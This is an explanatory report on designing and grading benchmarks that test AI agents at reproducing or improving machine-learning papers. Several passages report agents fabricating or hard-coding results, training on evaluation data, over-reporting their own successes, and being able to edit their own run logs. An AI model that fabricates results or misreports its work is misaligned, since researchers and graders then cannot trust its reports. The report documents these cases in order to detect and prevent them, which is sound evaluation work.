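The 30.7% gain on MNIST is impossible if the benchmark used the recorded baseline of 98.712%. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the largest possible gain is about 1.3%. The other gains on this task are all below 1%. The 30.7% may come from one faulty run or an error in the published results.

The UCR and Tiny-ImageNet scores are impossible for the same reason. AUC, which here measures how well a model separates anomalies from normal data, has a maximum of 1. The final tasks may have used different metrics or baselines from those in the table. But if the three scores are errors, they affect the headline result. Counting these three tasks as zero would reduce GPT-5's average gain with ARG in the 12-hour runs from 10.1% to 7.5%.

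The Astock score is possible but hard to believe. Two runs averaged almost perfect accuracy at predicting stock movements from news and financial data, and GPT-5 averaged about 99% in four shorter runs. The test answers may have leaked into the model's inputs, which can happen unintentionally. Confirming this would require the benchmark's logs.

On seven of the 48 tasks, no agent succeeded in any of the 24 runs. Three of those tasks use EMCAD, CycleNet and ABNet, for which the workers' notes describe a different experiment or trouble with the testing code. The agents may have been too weak. The released code may also fall short of the published score, in which case the agents had to close that gap before they could improve on the score. Checking that the code starts can't show which explanation is right.

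Running the original code in full and scoring the results with the task's own script would have helped with most of these cases. On Stanford Cars, it would have shown whether the script measured the harmonic mean. On the seven unsolved tasks, it would have shown whether the baseline was achievable. Tasks also need rules about what the agent may change, because this check couldn't have stopped an agent from changing the protocol afterwards.

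### Whether to leave out irreproducible papers

Stronger checks remove more papers, and benchmark builders disagree about whether this is good. Siegel and colleagues saw no need to include irreproducible papers in CORE-Bench, since they wanted to know whether agents could rerun working code. Salunkhe and colleagues object that a benchmark built only from papers with working code can't show what happens with papers without it. More than half of the fully verified papers in their conference sample lacked code or weights.

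Part of the disagreement comes from the word "irreproducible", which can describe a paper whose authors didn't release everything, or one whose published number can't be reproduced even with everything available. Salunkhe and colleagues make a convincing case for including the first kind. It is reasonable to ask an agent to train a missing model or write missing code, and researchers often have to do both.

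The second kind is harder to defend, because an agent shouldn't lose points for failing to obtain a number that nobody can obtain. RECLAIM sorts papers by what their authors released and doesn't test whether the published number can be reproduced, so it probably includes some of these papers without identifying them. Salunkhe and colleagues checked every link and compute estimate by hand but didn't have people reproduce the results, citing the effort involved and the difficulty of confirming the intended method with every paper's authors.

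They therefore can't explain an important group of failures. In 76 of the 400 planned runs, the agent followed the paper's method and finished the experiment but got a number outside the accepted range. The agent may have made a small mistake, the result may vary with the hardware and the random numbers used in training, or the paper itself may be wrong.

Published results that can't be reproduced could have a large effect on scores. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 14 of RECLAIM's 34 Run papers, or 41%. If ten of the 34 results were impossible to reproduce, its score would be 14 out of 24, or 58%. CORE-Bench avoids this ambiguity in principle because every task has a known solution, but Nadgir and colleagues later found four tasks in it that nobody could solve.

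Benchmark builders could keep RECLAIM's full range of releases, have people reproduce as many of the results as the budget allows, label the papers where they succeed, and report scores on those papers separately. Failures on the labeled papers would count against the agent. Builders could still use the other papers to see how agents cope with ordinary research, without assuming that a perfect score is possible.

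Successful agent runs can supply some of these labels without extra work. RECLAIM's four agents had 73 successes in total. These cover at most 73 different papers and at least 27, since the best agent reproduced 27 on its own. For the rest of the 100 papers, it is unknown whether anyone can get the published number on that hardware.

### What RECLAIM found in each tier

Salunkhe and colleagues ran four models once on each of the 100 papers: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B, MiniMax-M2.7 and Muse Spark 1.2. All four used the same simple scaffold and the same prompts. Four of the 400 runs never started. The best results were:

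| Tier | What the agent must do | Best agent | Papers reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Run or evaluate a complete release | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% |
| Retrain | Train the model first | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27% |
| Reimplement | Write the code from the paper | Muse Spark 1.2 | 15% |

The drop from Run to Retrain is uncertain. With about 33 papers in each tier, a gap of 14 points could easily be chance, and the other three models' rates on the two tiers differed by at most nine points. The drop to Reimplement is better supported. All four agents did worst on that tier, and the difference between DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 41% on Run papers and 12% on Reimplement papers was statistically significant.

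Complete releases can also lead the agent to measure the wrong released file, such as a different version of the model. This happened in 18 of the 136 runs on Run papers, and half as often in the Retrain tier. When there is no code, the agent typically writes the method without comparing any part of it with a number in the paper, so an early error carries through to the final result.

In the Retrain tier, DeepSeek-V4-Flash got at least a partial result on 22 of 33 papers, compared with nine for MiniMax-M2.7, but full reproduction rates across the four agents ranged only from 15% to 27%. The better agents got much further but didn't match many more numbers. This may be because some of the numbers can't be matched, though a difficult last step would produce the same pattern.

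These rates may not be the best that agents could achieve in 2026, because Salunkhe and colleagues didn't test the year's strongest models. They left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost. The same year, the best agents solved every task in the corrected CORE-Bench. Those tasks are easier, but the result suggests that stronger models would do better on at least RECLAIM's Run papers. With only one run per paper, small differences between the four agents mean little.

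The agents' own reports of success were unreliable. They reported 128 reproductions, while the language model that audited the runs counted 73 successes overall. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 and the auditor counted ten. DeepSeek-V4-Flash underreported, claiming 19 when the auditor counted 27. A builder who uses agents to find reproducible papers therefore needs to check the evidence for both reported successes and reported failures.

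### The ICML 2026 Open Reproductions challenge

In 2026, Hugging Face and AlphaXiv, a site for discussing research papers, organized a public event that used agents to test papers on a much larger scale. The event aimed to reproduce the major claims of every paper at that year's ICML conference, according to *Reproducing ICML 2026*, Hugging Face's guide for coding agents. Participants chose a paper, had their agents work through its claims and published a logbook, ideally with one page per claim.

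Abid (2026), in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, reports the outcome. Over 19 days, 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers, or about three per paper. The papers contained 35,908 extracted claims, an average of 16 each. An automated judge then assessed the logbooks:

| Outcome | Papers | Share of the 2,226 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one claim verified | About 1,135 | 51% |
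| Fully reproduced | 266 | 12% |
| At least one claim falsified or contested | About 510 | 23% |
| Independent teams got conflicting results | 242 | 11% |

The groups overlap, since a paper can have one verified claim and one contested claim. Whether the reproduction rate is 51% or 12% depends on what counts as reproducing a paper. A benchmark that uses one result per paper could draw on the larger group, as long as that result is the verified claim.

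According to Salunkhe and colleagues, the organizers told the judge, a language model, not to trust the agents' assessments of their own success in their logbooks, and re-verified every claimed falsification. The prizes were $4,000 in computing credits, and Hugging Face says its team read the logbooks before confirming the winners. Most of the positive results still depend on the automated judge.

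The shares don't measure the reproducibility rate for the whole conference either, because participants picked papers that interested them and presumably avoided very expensive experiments. Abid also lists missing artifacts and small-scale tests among the difficulties. If an agent trains a smaller model and doesn't see the reported effect, the original claim may still be right.

The 242 papers with conflicting results show the risk of relying on one attempt. If only one team had tried such a paper, the builder would have accepted or rejected it depending on which team that was. With several logbooks for the same paper, a person can compare the settings and often find where the teams diverged, which takes less work than starting from nothing.

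A new benchmark could draw on the 266 fully reproduced papers, which have passed a stronger check than DeltaML-Bench's candidates and are more recent. But agents have already succeeded on them, so a benchmark made only of these papers might be saturated from the start. The public logbooks, which contain working commands and final numbers, could also enter the training data of later models.

The partly reproduced papers may be more valuable. A builder could look for a paper with one claim that the teams verified and another that they left unfinished, then have a person complete the second experiment. The verified claim would be evidence that the code and data work, and the unfinished one could still be difficult for an agent.

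## Fixing the reference result and the rule for success

Once a repository runs, the builder has to decide which number the agent must obtain and how close the agent's result must be. The builder should make both decisions before testing any agent. Otherwise, they may be tempted to widen the accepted range after a near miss, or to choose whichever of a paper's results the agents happened to match.

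### What to record

A value such as 79.42% isn't a usable reference result by itself. A paper can report dozens of accuracies for different models and datasets, and an agent can get the right number from the wrong experiment. Salunkhe and colleagues therefore store several linked facts for each RECLAIM paper. Their record for SharpZO contains:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Configuration | SharpZO applied to one version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using 16 training images per category |
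| Metric | Accuracy, in percent |
| Dataset split | The test set of EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images |
| Value | 79.42% |
| Kind of target | Land near the value |

Under the grading rules, a result must fall within 5% of the published value unless the paper states its own tolerance. For SharpZO that is 3.97 percentage points either way, so an agent succeeds with any accuracy from 75.45% to 83.39%. The agent sees the metric, the value and the test set, but has to work out the configuration from the paper.

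The fields must also be consistent with each other. In their classifier's instructions, Salunkhe and colleagues warned against two kinds of mismatch: a 2.37× speedup paired with a setting that can't produce such a speedup, and a run on a single dataset paired with an average over 19 benchmarks. An agent could follow either configuration perfectly and still fail.

The record should also show whether the value came from the paper, as in RECLAIM, or from the builder's own runs, as in SUPER and CORE-Bench. A builder who has run the code several times should keep every result, because the average alone doesn't show how much a correct answer can vary.

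Some claims aren't about a single value. Of RECLAIM's 100 targets, the agent must come close to a number in 62, beat a baseline in 21 and clear a threshold in 14. One concerns the size of a difference, one gives a range, and one has no type recorded. The type of target matters because competing methods often have similar scores. One of the baseline comparisons involves accuracies of 79.30% and 81.94%. A 5% tolerance around either would include the other, so an agent could pass without showing which method was better.

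Many tasks require more than one number, so the builder also needs a rule for combining the results into one score. SUPER gives credit for the share of values that are correct. In CORE-Bench, where a paper can have up to eight questions, one wrong answer fails the task. An agent with three of four answers right would get 75% under the first rule and 0% under the second.

SUPER also measures progress separately. For each expert solution, its builders chose two to six pieces of output, such as a message that training has finished, and count how many appear in the agent's run. The count distinguishes an agent that fails at the last step from one that never loads the data, but it can't replace checking the final answer.

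### Why one tolerance doesn't suit every metric

A 5% tolerance can be generous for one metric and nearly impossible to meet for another. These four targets from RECLAIM all have the "land near the value" type:

| Published value | Range within 5% | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision of 98.89 | 93.95 to 100 | The shortfall from a perfect score can be over five times the published one |
| Image quality of 27.69 decibels | 26.31 to 29.07 | The squared error can be about 38% higher |
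| Squared error of 0.000001259 | 0.000001196 to 0.000001322 | A small change in training could cause a miss |
| Distance of about 0 cm | Exactly 0 cm | The range has no width |

The second row follows from the decibel scale, which is logarithmic. A drop of 1.38 decibels multiplies the squared error by 10^0.138, or about 1.37.

SUPER instead uses a fixed tolerance of 0.01, so how strict it is depends on the units. The agent can be off by one percentage point if the builder records an accuracy as 0.845, but by only a hundredth of a point if the builder records it as 84.5. The tolerance would also be useless for the squared error in the third row, because an agent could pass with a value thousands of times too large.

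Even a tolerance taken from the paper can mislead. One RECLAIM target is an accuracy of 94.57 ± 0.33. Authors often use the second number for the standard deviation between their own runs. If 0.33 is a standard deviation and results are normally distributed, about a third of correct runs would fall outside the range. A builder should check what the "±" means before using the range as a pass mark.

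### CORE-Bench's prediction interval

Siegel and colleagues based each CORE-Bench tolerance on how much the result varied. They ran each paper's code three times and used the results to calculate a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the next correct result 95% of the time.

The standard formula assumes that results from correct runs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The agent's result then has variance σ², and the average of the three earlier runs has variance σ²/3. The variance of the difference between them is the sum, σ²(1 + 1/3).

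The builder doesn't know σ and has to estimate it with s, the standard deviation of the three results. To allow for that uncertainty, the formula uses Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of runs. In that distribution, 95% of values lie within 4.303 of zero. The interval is therefore:

mean ± 4.303 × s × √(1 + 1/3) = mean ± 4.97s

In other words, the agent can be about five standard deviations away from the average.

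Suppose three runs give accuracies of 0.841, 0.845 and 0.849. The mean is 0.845 and s is 0.004, so the half-width under CORE-Bench's rule is 0.020 and the agent passes with anything from 0.825 to 0.865. SUPER's rule, with 0.845 as the reference result, would accept 0.835 to 0.855. An agent that skipped a step and got 0.830 would pass in CORE-Bench and fail in SUPER. When s is below about 0.002, CORE-Bench's rule is stricter.

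SUPER's fixed tolerance works because its builders kept only experiments whose results barely changed between runs. If correct runs had a standard deviation of 0.01, almost half of them would fall outside the tolerance around a reference result taken from a single run.

CORE-Bench's interval is so wide mainly because three runs say little about the true variation. More runs narrow it quickly:

| Runs by the builder | t | Half-width |
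|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.706 | 15.6s |
| 3 | 4.303 | 5.0s |
| 5 | 2.776 | 3.0s |
| 10 | 2.262 | 2.4s |

With three runs, s is also unreliable. About 22% of the time it will be less than half the true standard deviation, and about 11% of the time it will be more than one and a half times as large. Two papers whose results vary equally could easily get tolerances that differ by a factor of three. Going from three runs to five is probably worth the extra compute when each run takes under 45 minutes, the limit CORE-Bench sets.

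An interval can also be too wide to test anything. Siegel and colleagues rejected a paper whose code reported a probability of 0.42 on one run and 0.78 on the next. If a third run had landed halfway between them, the interval would have run from about −0.3 to 1.5, and every possible probability would have counted as correct. The benchmark therefore needs its rule that results vary little between runs.

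Only 17 of the 181 questions had answers that varied. For the rest, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which caused the rounding errors that Carlini found. A builder can prevent this by setting a minimum tolerance, such as half a unit in the last digit the question asks for.

### Percentage improvement in DeltaML-Bench

DeltaML-Bench has no upper limit on success, since agents have to beat the published score by as much as they can. Moukpe and colleagues convert every result to a percentage so that they can average over different metrics. When a higher score is better, the formula is:

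gain = 100 × (agent's score − baseline) / baseline

When a lower score is better, it becomes:

gain = 100 × (baseline − agent's score) / baseline

They set any negative gain to zero.

The formulas put very different limits on the possible gain for different tasks. The task of recognizing gestures from wireless signals has a baseline accuracy of 93.94%, so a perfect agent would gain 6.06 / 93.94, or 6.45%. On a task scored by its error, a perfect agent would reduce the error to zero and gain 100%. A low baseline on a 100-point scale allows an even larger gain. The news-summarization task starts from 27.4 points, so its limit is about 265%.

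The choice of metric can affect an agent's score more than the quality of its work. In one of GPT-5's four six-hour runs on the gesture task, the agent beat the baseline by 5.4%, which implies an accuracy of 99.0%. If the paper had reported error rate instead of accuracy, the same model would have scored an improvement of about 84%, because it removed that share of the baseline's errors.

A few tasks therefore dominate the averages. Moukpe and colleagues tested eight combinations of model, scaffold and time limit, and the five best tasks supplied between 58.0% and 97.8% of all positive improvement. The share was highest for GPT-5 with the simpler of the two scaffolds in six-hour runs, where the summarization task alone supplied more than half of the total.

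Moukpe and colleagues warn readers not to treat the average gains as typical. Even with ARG, the better scaffold, GPT-5's median gain across the 48 tasks was about 0.6% in the six-hour runs, while its average gain was 10.3%.

An alternative is to measure the agent's gain as a share of the largest possible gain. For accuracy, that means dividing the gain by the distance between the baseline and 100%, which would give the gesture run 84%. But tiny changes look large when the baseline is close to the maximum. With a baseline of 99.9%, one extra correct answer in 10,000 would count as a 10% improvement. This measure also needs a known maximum, which some metrics don't have.

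No single conversion seems to solve the problem, so a builder should publish the raw scores and the median gain alongside the average. Storing each metric's maximum and minimum would also let the scoring program reject impossible results.

### Beating a baseline by luck

In DeltaML-Bench, any gain above zero counts as a success. Without complete runs of the original code, nobody knows how often an agent could succeed by submitting that code unchanged.

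Suppose the published score equals the average the code would reach over many runs, and results are equally likely to fall above or below that average. An unchanged rerun then beats the published score half the time. The chance that at least one of four independent reruns beats it is 1 − (1/2)⁴, or about 94%.

If the published score also comes from one random run, the chance is somewhat lower. The published score and the four tries are then five draws from the same distribution, each equally likely to be the best, so at least one try beats the published score 80% of the time. If the authors published the best of five runs, the chance falls to 4/9, or 44%, by the same reasoning.

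| What the authors published | One try | Two tries | Four tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average of many runs | 50% | 75% | 94% |
| A single run | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| The best of five runs | 17% | 29% | 44% |

These figures assume that the runs are independent, that ties don't occur, that the agent's machine and software give the same distribution of results as the authors' did, and that the released code is the code that produced the published score. If the released code is missing a step, unchanged reruns will succeed less often. If it always gives exactly the published number, they will never succeed.

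GPT-5 with ARG beat the baseline in 33.9% of its six-hour runs and 49.0% of its 12-hour runs. If every baseline were the average of its own reruns, an agent that changed nothing would also succeed about half the time, so the success rate alone can't distinguish real improvements from lucky reruns. The agent may still have made real improvements, because many published scores are probably higher than the released code usually reaches, and some of the reported gains are much too large to be ordinary variation.

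Setting negative gains to zero also turns noise into a positive average. If unchanged reruns follow a normal distribution around the baseline, their average gain after this step is about 0.4 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 1% of the baseline, an agent that changes nothing would average a 0.4% gain. GPT-5's median gain with ARG was only slightly larger.

An agent can also increase its chances of success within a single run. Moukpe and colleagues let agents check their scores before submitting, so an agent could train the same model several times and submit whichever version happened to score highest.

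### How much agents themselves vary

An agent can make different decisions each time it tries a task, which adds to the variation from the code's randomness. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, measured this on a task much like those in DeltaML-Bench. They gave agents working code that predicts late flights and asked them to improve it. They scored each resulting model by its AUC on a million flights the agents never saw. AUC here is the chance that the model ranks a random late flight above a random on-time one.

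In the main experiment, they ran each of six pairings of agent software and language model 52 times. The typical standard deviation between runs of the same pairing was 0.0107, slightly more than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. When they compared pairings using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that telling the pairings apart reliably would take about 39 to 113 runs of each.

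When they reran an agent's finished code, the score changed by only about 0.0002, so nearly all the variation came from the agents' work rather than from retraining. Neural network results can depend much more on chance. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite a 2020 study in which Dodge and colleagues trained one language model 2,100 times, changing only the random seed (the number that starts a program's random choices), and got substantially different results.

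A builder therefore needs to run the original code repeatedly to find how large an improvement must be to count as real, and to run each agent repeatedly to find whether one is better than another. DeltaML-Bench's two or four runs per task are too few to rank agents on a single task, though averaging over 48 tasks reduces the problem.

Repeated attempts are still useful for someone who only wants a good model. In the flight study, using a separate set of flights to pick the best of three attempts typically raised the final AUC by 0.0081. A benchmark that reports the best of several attempts should therefore give every agent the same number of attempts.

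### Requiring a real improvement

The simplest remedy is to run the original code several times with different seeds, using the benchmark's own machines and scoring script. The average of those runs becomes the baseline, and their spread determines how large a gain the agent needs to succeed.

The prediction interval works here too, but only one side matters. With five baseline runs, requiring the agent to beat their average by 2.132 × s × √(1 + 1/5), or 2.34s, means an unchanged rerun would pass only 5% of the time, where s is the standard deviation of the baseline runs. If five runs of NeuralWalker gave an average error of 0.0650 with a standard deviation of 0.0010, the agent would need an error below 0.0627.

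That margin is set for only one try. With four tries, the chance that at least one unchanged rerun passes could be as high as 19%. To keep that chance at 5%, the builder would need a margin of about 3.83s, or an error below 0.0612. A stricter margin also rejects small but real improvements, so the builder may prefer to run the baseline more times to reduce the uncertainty.

The builder should also choose new seeds and run the agent's final code several times. This removes most of the benefit of submitting one lucky model, and lets the builder compare the agent's average score with the reference average. A test set that the agent can't query would also help, since an agent that checks its score repeatedly will tend to choose changes that suit the test examples.

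Even a hidden test set can overstate an agent's improvement if it closely resembles the data used for tuning. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's agents tuned their models on flights from 2006, and the hidden test flights came from the same year. On flights from 2007, the models' gain over the starting code was only about a third as large.

RECLAIM has a smaller version of the zero-threshold problem. In its 21 comparisons with a baseline, a method that scores 41% against the baseline's 40% passes. The grading rules require the agent to run both methods rather than copy the baseline's score from the paper, which removes differences between machines. But if the methods were equally good and the agent ran each once, it would confirm the claim about half the time.

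### Checking that the number came from a real run

Some agents on DeltaML-Bench fabricated results, so graders have to check how an agent got its number as well as whether the number is right. Moukpe and colleagues look for signs of real training, use a program to search the submitted code for hard-coded scores, and have language models review the full record of the run. These checks can flag honest work, since a very small model might fall below the minimum size they set for saved models. Moukpe and colleagues didn't estimate how often the checks flag honest work or miss fabricated results.

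For RECLAIM, Salunkhe and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 trace each result back to its run and grade the run from 0 to 10. The grader checks that the run used the right dataset, model and settings, and searches the code for a hard-coded copy of the reported number. If the agent saved its predictions, the grader can write a short script to recalculate the score, but it doesn't repeat the training.

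An agent can use the authors' released code, data and weights, but averaging the scores in a released results file doesn't count as reproducing the result. Those scores would give the published number even if the paper were wrong. An agent that reports doing this gets at most 4 points, and one that presents the number as its own measurement gets zero.

Three people then graded the 396 runs that had started, without seeing the model's scores. Measured against their verdicts, the model's F1 for identifying reproduced results was 0.82. F1 combines the share of the model's accepted runs that were correct with the share of all correct runs that it accepted. The model accepted 73 runs. If the people had also accepted 73, an F1 of 0.82 would mean that about 60 runs were accepted by both, and that each accepted about 13 that the other rejected.

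That is good enough to show that most attempts failed, but not to rank agents with similar results. The two best agents reproduced 27 and 23 papers, and a few grading mistakes could close that gap. Only one person graded each run, so it is also unclear how often two graders would have agreed.

The pass mark matters even when the grader makes no mistakes. Salunkhe and colleagues count a score of 8 or more as a reproduction, and 52 of the 73 successful runs scored exactly 8, meaning they met the target with minor caveats. With a pass mark of 9, the overall success rate would fall from 18% to 5%. The researchers fixed the rules before grading the runs they report, so they couldn't adjust the pass mark to suit the results.

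A real run can still break the rules of the task. In the flight study, ten of the 312 runs in the main experiment trained on data meant only for evaluation or used information from the flights they were scoring. These ten included the seven highest-scoring runs, and excluding them lowered the best AUC from 0.8293 to 0.7695. To find them, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka traced how each finished program used its data, then read every flagged case themselves.

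Graders also depend on the records they receive. In RECLAIM, the agent can edit the folder that holds its command log and run transcript, and the software doesn't detect changes. Salunkhe and colleagues tell the grader to treat everything in the folder as unverified, but a careful forgery could still look consistent. Keeping a second copy of the logs where the agent can't write would be an easy fix.

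## Spreading tasks over research fields

Even when every task is graded correctly, a benchmark's average score can mislead if most of its tasks come from one field. One reason to include different kinds of papers is to test whether an agent's skill carries over between them. This is why Siegel and colleagues included three disciplines and two programming languages in CORE-Bench. Such a test requires enough tasks of each kind, but the proportions don't have to be realistic.

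The second reason is to support claims about research in general, such as "agents can improve on a third of published machine-learning results". Such claims require a mix of tasks that resembles the mix of published papers, or a way to correct for the difference.

### Ways in which papers differ

Papers differ most visibly in field, but also in data type, programming language, code quality and the kind of difficulty they pose for an agent. A benchmark can be broad in one of these ways and narrow in another.

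*SUPER* is narrow in field and language, because it covers mostly text-based research and only Python. Its builders studied kinds of difficulty in more detail. They took the experts' finished solutions and removed the steps that dealt with one particular problem. They then ran the steps that didn't depend on the missing ones and asked the agent to fill the gap. This produced 152 small problems from the 45 expert tasks:

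| Kind of problem | Share of problems | Average lines of code in the expert's solution | Solved by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running on a CPU | 7% | 5.1 | 73% |
| Errors and bugs | 9% | 5.8 | 61% |
| Library versions | 20% | 4.1 | 54% |
| Running the final step and reporting results | 25% | 6.5 | 43% |
| Experiment settings | 13% | 8.2 | 38% |
| Loading and changing data | 24% | 22.7 | 27% |

The agents did better when an error message identified the problem. They did worse when they had to explore the repository, and they often invented an option such as "n_examples=10" instead of checking which options the script accepted. Success rates varied by 46 percentage points, even though the field and language barely changed. A benchmark that drew tasks from ten fields but included only version conflicts would therefore be less varied than its list of fields suggests.

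Differences between fields often overlap with differences in programming language. In CORE-Bench's original tests, agents did much better on Python papers than on R papers. Siegel and colleagues give two reasons: R code often produced a whole PDF manuscript that the agent had to search, and R packages could take much longer to install. Agents also did best on computer science, but those papers are mostly in Python, so the field itself may not be easier.

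The type of question also differs by field. About two-thirds of CORE-Bench's computer-science papers have only text questions, compared with about a fifth of its papers in medicine and social science. The remaining papers have at least one question about a figure or other image. At the Easy level, GPT-4o answered 88% of text questions correctly and 59% of image questions. To separate the effects of field, programming language and question type, a builder would need computer-science papers in R and social-science papers in Python, with similar questions for both.

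*REPRO-BENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three agents on 112 social-science papers, most of which use Stata, a commercial statistics program. All three did better on R than on Stata. Hu and colleagues suggest that language models handle R better because it is free and more widely used. Stata also writes its error messages to log files, and some agents treated the empty screen as a sign that the code had produced no consistent result.

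Accuracy fell further for papers that used several languages, and CORE-Bench has no such papers. Mixed data formats seemed to make no difference. Hu and colleagues report average accuracies of 54% for papers with one format and 52% for those with several. Both figures are far above any agent's overall accuracy, so they are probably sums over the three agents, which would make the averages about 18% and 17%.

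REPRO-BENCH also shows that untidy code is worth including, because it reveals a weakness in agents that neatly packaged code would not. Its packages contain 142 files on average. When agents gave fully reproducible papers the lowest rating, the most common cause was that they couldn't find files stored in an unexpected folder.

### Counting the effective number of fields

A list of fields doesn't show how evenly the tasks are spread. DeltaML-Bench covers five fields, but 23 of its 48 tasks are in computer vision. Nine are "tabular or other", a category that includes clinical and financial data. Eight are about time series, seven about graphs or molecules, and one about language.

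A simple measure of the spread is the effective number of fields:

effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²)

Each p is one field's share of the tasks. If all five fields had equal shares, the result would be 5, and if one field had every task, it would be 1. For DeltaML-Bench, the calculation is:

48² / (23² + 9² + 8² + 7² + 1²) = 2,304 / 724 ≈ 3.2

The benchmark is therefore about as concentrated as one with 3.2 equally sized fields. Removing the language task would lower this figure only slightly, to about 3.1.

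The same calculation can be applied to CORE-Bench and to *NatureBench* (Wang, Cheng, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), whose 90 tasks ask agents to match or beat results from Nature-family journals:

| Benchmark | Tasks or papers in each field | Number of fields | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench | 37, 28, 25 | 3 | 2.9 |
| DeltaML-Bench | 23, 9, 8, 7, 1 | 5 | 3.2 |
| NatureBench | 31, 16, 14, 13, 11, 5 | 6 | 4.7 |

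These figures depend on how the builder defines a field, so they don't show that NatureBench is the broadest. Three of its six fields are cellular omics (large-scale measurements of cells), protein biology and biomedical modeling. If these were counted as one field, biology, that field would contain 61 of the 90 tasks, and the effective number of fields would fall from 4.7 to 2.0. CORE-Bench's computer science category could contain nearly all of DeltaML-Bench. The measure is most useful for comparing versions of one benchmark under the same field definitions.

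REPRO-BENCH covers a narrower range of subjects than the label "social science" suggests. Of its 112 papers, 92 come from one project that rechecked work in leading economics and political-science journals. Hu and colleagues added the other 20 to include more papers with known problems, so that half the papers have ratings of 1 or 2 and half have ratings of 3 or 4. These additions balanced the ratings but did little to widen the range of subjects.

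### Tasks that share a dataset or model

Tasks in the same field can also share a dataset. Judging by their names, the 48 tasks in DeltaML-Bench use only 39 different datasets. Three tasks use Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), three use the colonoscopy images in Kvasir-SEG, and three use ETTh1, a set of readings from an electricity transformer. CIFAR-10, MNIST and Tiny ImageNet, all collections of small images, appear in two tasks each.

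Some tasks use the same model on different datasets. GatedGCN appears in three tasks, and a method called PRO-DSC appears in two. An agent that finds a good change to GatedGCN's training settings could benefit from the same idea in all three.

Linking every pair of tasks that shares a dataset or a named model divides the benchmark into 36 groups. The largest has four tasks, because the GatedGCN task on MNIST connects the other two GatedGCN tasks to the other MNIST task. If all the tasks in a group always succeeded or failed together, the benchmark would provide as much evidence as about 27 independent tasks. This estimate uses the same formula as before, with groups in place of fields.

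That is a worst case, and the results suggest that the real loss is much smaller. In six-hour runs with the ARG scaffold, GPT-5 succeeded in 100%, 50% and 0% of its runs on the three Fashion-MNIST tasks. On both Kvasir-SEG and ETTh1, the rates were 75%, 25% and 0%. The three tasks on each dataset differ from each other about as much as tasks across the whole benchmark do.

The overlap matters more when interpreting a field's score. Three of the eight time-series tasks use data from one electrical transformer, so their average is a weaker measure of general forecasting ability than an average over eight different datasets would be. Limiting each dataset to one task would have freed nine places for tasks that use other data.

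### What DeltaML-Bench's results by field can support

Moukpe and colleagues report large differences between fields. GPT-5 with ARG succeeded in 100% of six-hour runs on language tasks, 58.3% on tabular and other tasks, and 17.9% on graphs and molecules.

The language figure comes from four runs on one task, summarizing news articles. Four successes are decent evidence that GPT-5 can beat that paper's baseline, but they tell us almost nothing about translation, question answering or other language research. Moukpe and colleagues advise interpreting the figure cautiously. The same caution applies to their figures on cheating. Claude Sonnet 4, with the simpler scaffold, has a 100% cheating rate for language because the auditors flagged all four of its runs on this task.

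The graph result is also less certain than the number of runs suggests. GPT-5 succeeded in five of 28 runs, but these were four runs on each of only seven tasks, and repeated runs on one task provide little evidence of how the agent would do on another graph paper. A standard 95% interval, from about 4% to 32%, would treat the runs as 28 independent observations.

A better method is to average the runs for each task first and then treat each task as one observation:

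mean ± t × s / √n

Here n is the number of tasks, s is the standard deviation of their success rates, and t again comes from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For graphs, the seven rates are 0%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 25%, 50% and 50%. Their mean is 17.9%, s is 23.8 percentage points and t is 2.447:

17.9 ± 2.447 × 23.8 / √7 = 17.9 ± 22.0

The interval goes from 0% to about 40%. The formula gives a lower limit of −4%, which is impossible and a sign that the method is only approximate with so few tasks.

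Moukpe and colleagues don't list the field of every task, but grouping the tasks by name reproduces all of their published averages. That grouping gives these intervals for GPT-5 with ARG:

| Field | Tasks | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 1 | 100% | Cannot be calculated |
| Tabular or other | 9 | 58.3% | 28% to 89% |
| Time series | 8 | 40.6% | 16% to 65% |
| Computer vision | 23 | 23.9% | 10% to 38% |
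| Graphs or molecules | 7 | 17.9% | 0% to 40% |
| All tasks | 48 | 33.9% | 24% to 44% |

The language interval can't be calculated because one task gives no information about how much tasks vary.

Repeated runs can make results look much more precise than they are. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for analyzing evaluations, standard errors that allow for repeated sampling can be more than three times the usual ones. Its statistical method comes from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). With four runs per task, the adjusted standard error can be at most about twice the usual one. For DeltaML-Bench's 48 tasks together, it is about 1.5 times as large.

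The 40-point gap between tabular and graph tasks is a little larger than its margin of error of about 34 points. However, it is also the largest of the six gaps between the four fields with more than one task, and picking the largest makes a chance result more likely.

Some of the tabular successes are also doubtful. GPT-5 beat the baseline in every run on four of the nine tasks, including Astock and MIMIC-III. Its gains on those two are large enough to suggest a problem with the data or the evaluation. If neither counted as a success, the field's success rate would fall from 58% to 36%, below the rate for time series.

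Moukpe and colleagues describe graph tasks as consistently the hardest, but in the 12-hour runs GPT-5 with ARG had about the same success rate on graphs (42.9%) as on computer vision (43.5%). The order of the fields by difficulty also depends on the model. In the six-hour runs with ARG, GPT-5 did better on time series than on computer vision, while Claude Sonnet 4 did better on computer vision.

The results are better suited to comparing agents on the same tasks. On time series, GPT-5 succeeded in 6% of runs with the simpler scaffold and 41% with ARG, and Moukpe and colleagues found the difference statistically significant. Both scaffolds were tested on the same eight tasks, so easier papers can't explain the difference, but it could change with another eight tasks.

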